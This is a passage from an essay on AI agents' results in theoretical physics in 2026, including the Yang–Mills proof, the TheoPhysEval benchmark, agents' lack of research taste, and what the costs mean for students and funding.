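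They remark that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the theorem that was announced. That question belongs to the third stage of research, making a question precise enough to calculate or prove, and experts still had to do part of this work. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the original announcement was also broader, covering the theory of the strong force and completions of the Standard Model. The committee has released that material without assessing it.

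So the statement that agents have made no notable breakthrough is out of date, at least for mathematical physics. Someone could still defend it for physics in a narrower sense, because nobody doubted that Yang–Mills theory worked and the proof yields no new predictions. It is unclear how much people steered the AI. In early November 2026, von Hippel wrote in *Yang-Mills Exists*, on 4gravitons, that OpenAI had said little about how it got the result.

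He thinks physicists who are indifferent to the proof may be mistaken. They learned not to wait for rigorous mathematics because it was slow, but with AI it no longer is. Many disputes about quantum gravity concern what a theory implies, such as whether loop quantum gravity can produce a world like ours. If someone stated such a theory as precise axioms, an AI might be able to settle the dispute with a proof.

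This is a good objection to drawing a fixed line between calculation and the rest of research, because a question that depends on judgment today can become a calculation once somebody formalises it. Cheap calculation also makes judgment less important, since a physicist who can test an idea for three dollars can afford to test many bad ones. But finding out which theory describes the real world takes experiments, not just proofs, as von Hippel also says.

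### Changing direction, and taste

Chandra and colleagues find that current agents fall short in two ways. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good researcher can find a related one that is easier and just as interesting, but agents aren't good at this. Agents also lack "taste", and when asked for new problems, they dwell on details that a human might find dull. The team bases these impressions on experience and conversations, can't quantify them, and acknowledges that other researchers may have had different experiences.

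TheoPhysEval can't test the first point, because an agent that swapped its problem for a better one would score zero. But the results on open problems suggest that agents are at least somewhat flexible. The judges rated about 70% of Astra's attempts at these problems as substantial partial progress, such as a proof for a family of cases or an improved bound. Researchers often work toward similar partial results when they can't solve the full problem. On a problem about percolation, which concerns how connections spread through a random network, Astra also replaced an invalid argument about local probabilities with an exact identity on small grids that wrap around at the edges.

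Chandra and colleagues probably mean something larger, namely abandoning the original question and finding another that is worth the effort. An agent needs taste to do that well, so the two weaknesses may be the same weakness.

Schwartz (2026) had a similar experience with Claude, a different company's model. *Claude-shaped science* describes BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that he built with Claude. Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields, but many were technically correct and of little scientific interest until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. Anthropic published this account on its own site and had no obvious reason to play down Claude's scientific taste.

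These are still anecdotes. A better test would have specialists rank research proposals without knowing whether agents or physicists wrote them. The specialists would often disagree, since physicists are far from a consensus on what makes a problem interesting, but if agents had much better or worse taste than physicists, the rankings should still show it.

The prominent results of 2026 don't settle the matter either, because people chose all the problems:

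| Result | Who chose the problem | Where the approach came from | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-loop amplitude | Von Hippel, after a talk by the physicist Anastasia Volovich | Published papers by Dixon and others | The whole calculation |
| Chiral particles on a lattice | Craig, from a long-standing list of open problems | Craig's strategy, revised with Astra and experts | Most of the proof and the checks |
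| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | People at OpenAI, from the Millennium Prize Problems | Partly earlier work; OpenAI has said little | The proof |

Nobody seems to have asked the AI to pick a problem in any of these cases. Companies have their own reasons for choosing famous problems. Von Hippel, on 4gravitons, describes AI work in mathematics and physics as a mixture of publicity, benchmarking and employees' spare-time projects.

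Someone who fully accepted Tabarrok's view of AI answers as the ground truth could still agree with Chandra and colleagues about taste, because his view concerns who is right about a calculation, not who should decide what to calculate.

### Students and money

Until recently, some TheoPhysEval problems would have made good first projects for a new researcher and perhaps led to an original result. A student can now buy the answer to one for about two dollars, so Chandra and colleagues say supervisors should no longer assign them unless everyone understands that the purpose is to work through the problem, not to get the answer.

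The exercise may be as useful as ever, but the student loses the satisfaction of being first and perhaps a publication. The loss could also affect the field's senior ranks. The people who steered or checked this year's AI results, such as Craig, Dixon and Gross, had spent decades doing calculations themselves. If that is how physicists acquire taste, the field will need to give students another reason to calculate.

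Young physicists are already worried about how AI will affect their careers. Physics World reports that a session on the subject at the American Physical Society's summit in Denver drew a crowd looking for practical advice, but that the discussion was mostly philosophical.

The other concern is money. Theoretical physics has needed fewer resources than experimental physics, which has helped put researchers on a more equal footing. Chandra and colleagues expect harder problems to cost more to solve with AI, and the figures so far support this. Astra's runs cost a few dollars per problem, and the nine-loop calculation cost a few thousand in total. Von Hippel estimates that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium problems, cost USD 15 million.

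Many research groups could afford the middle figure. Von Hippel says he has applied for grants that set aside more than USD 1,000 a year for travel. But the cost is still high for a student or a poorly funded department, particularly if the first attempt fails. Prices may well fall, but a group that has to wait for that may find that a richer one has already done the calculation.
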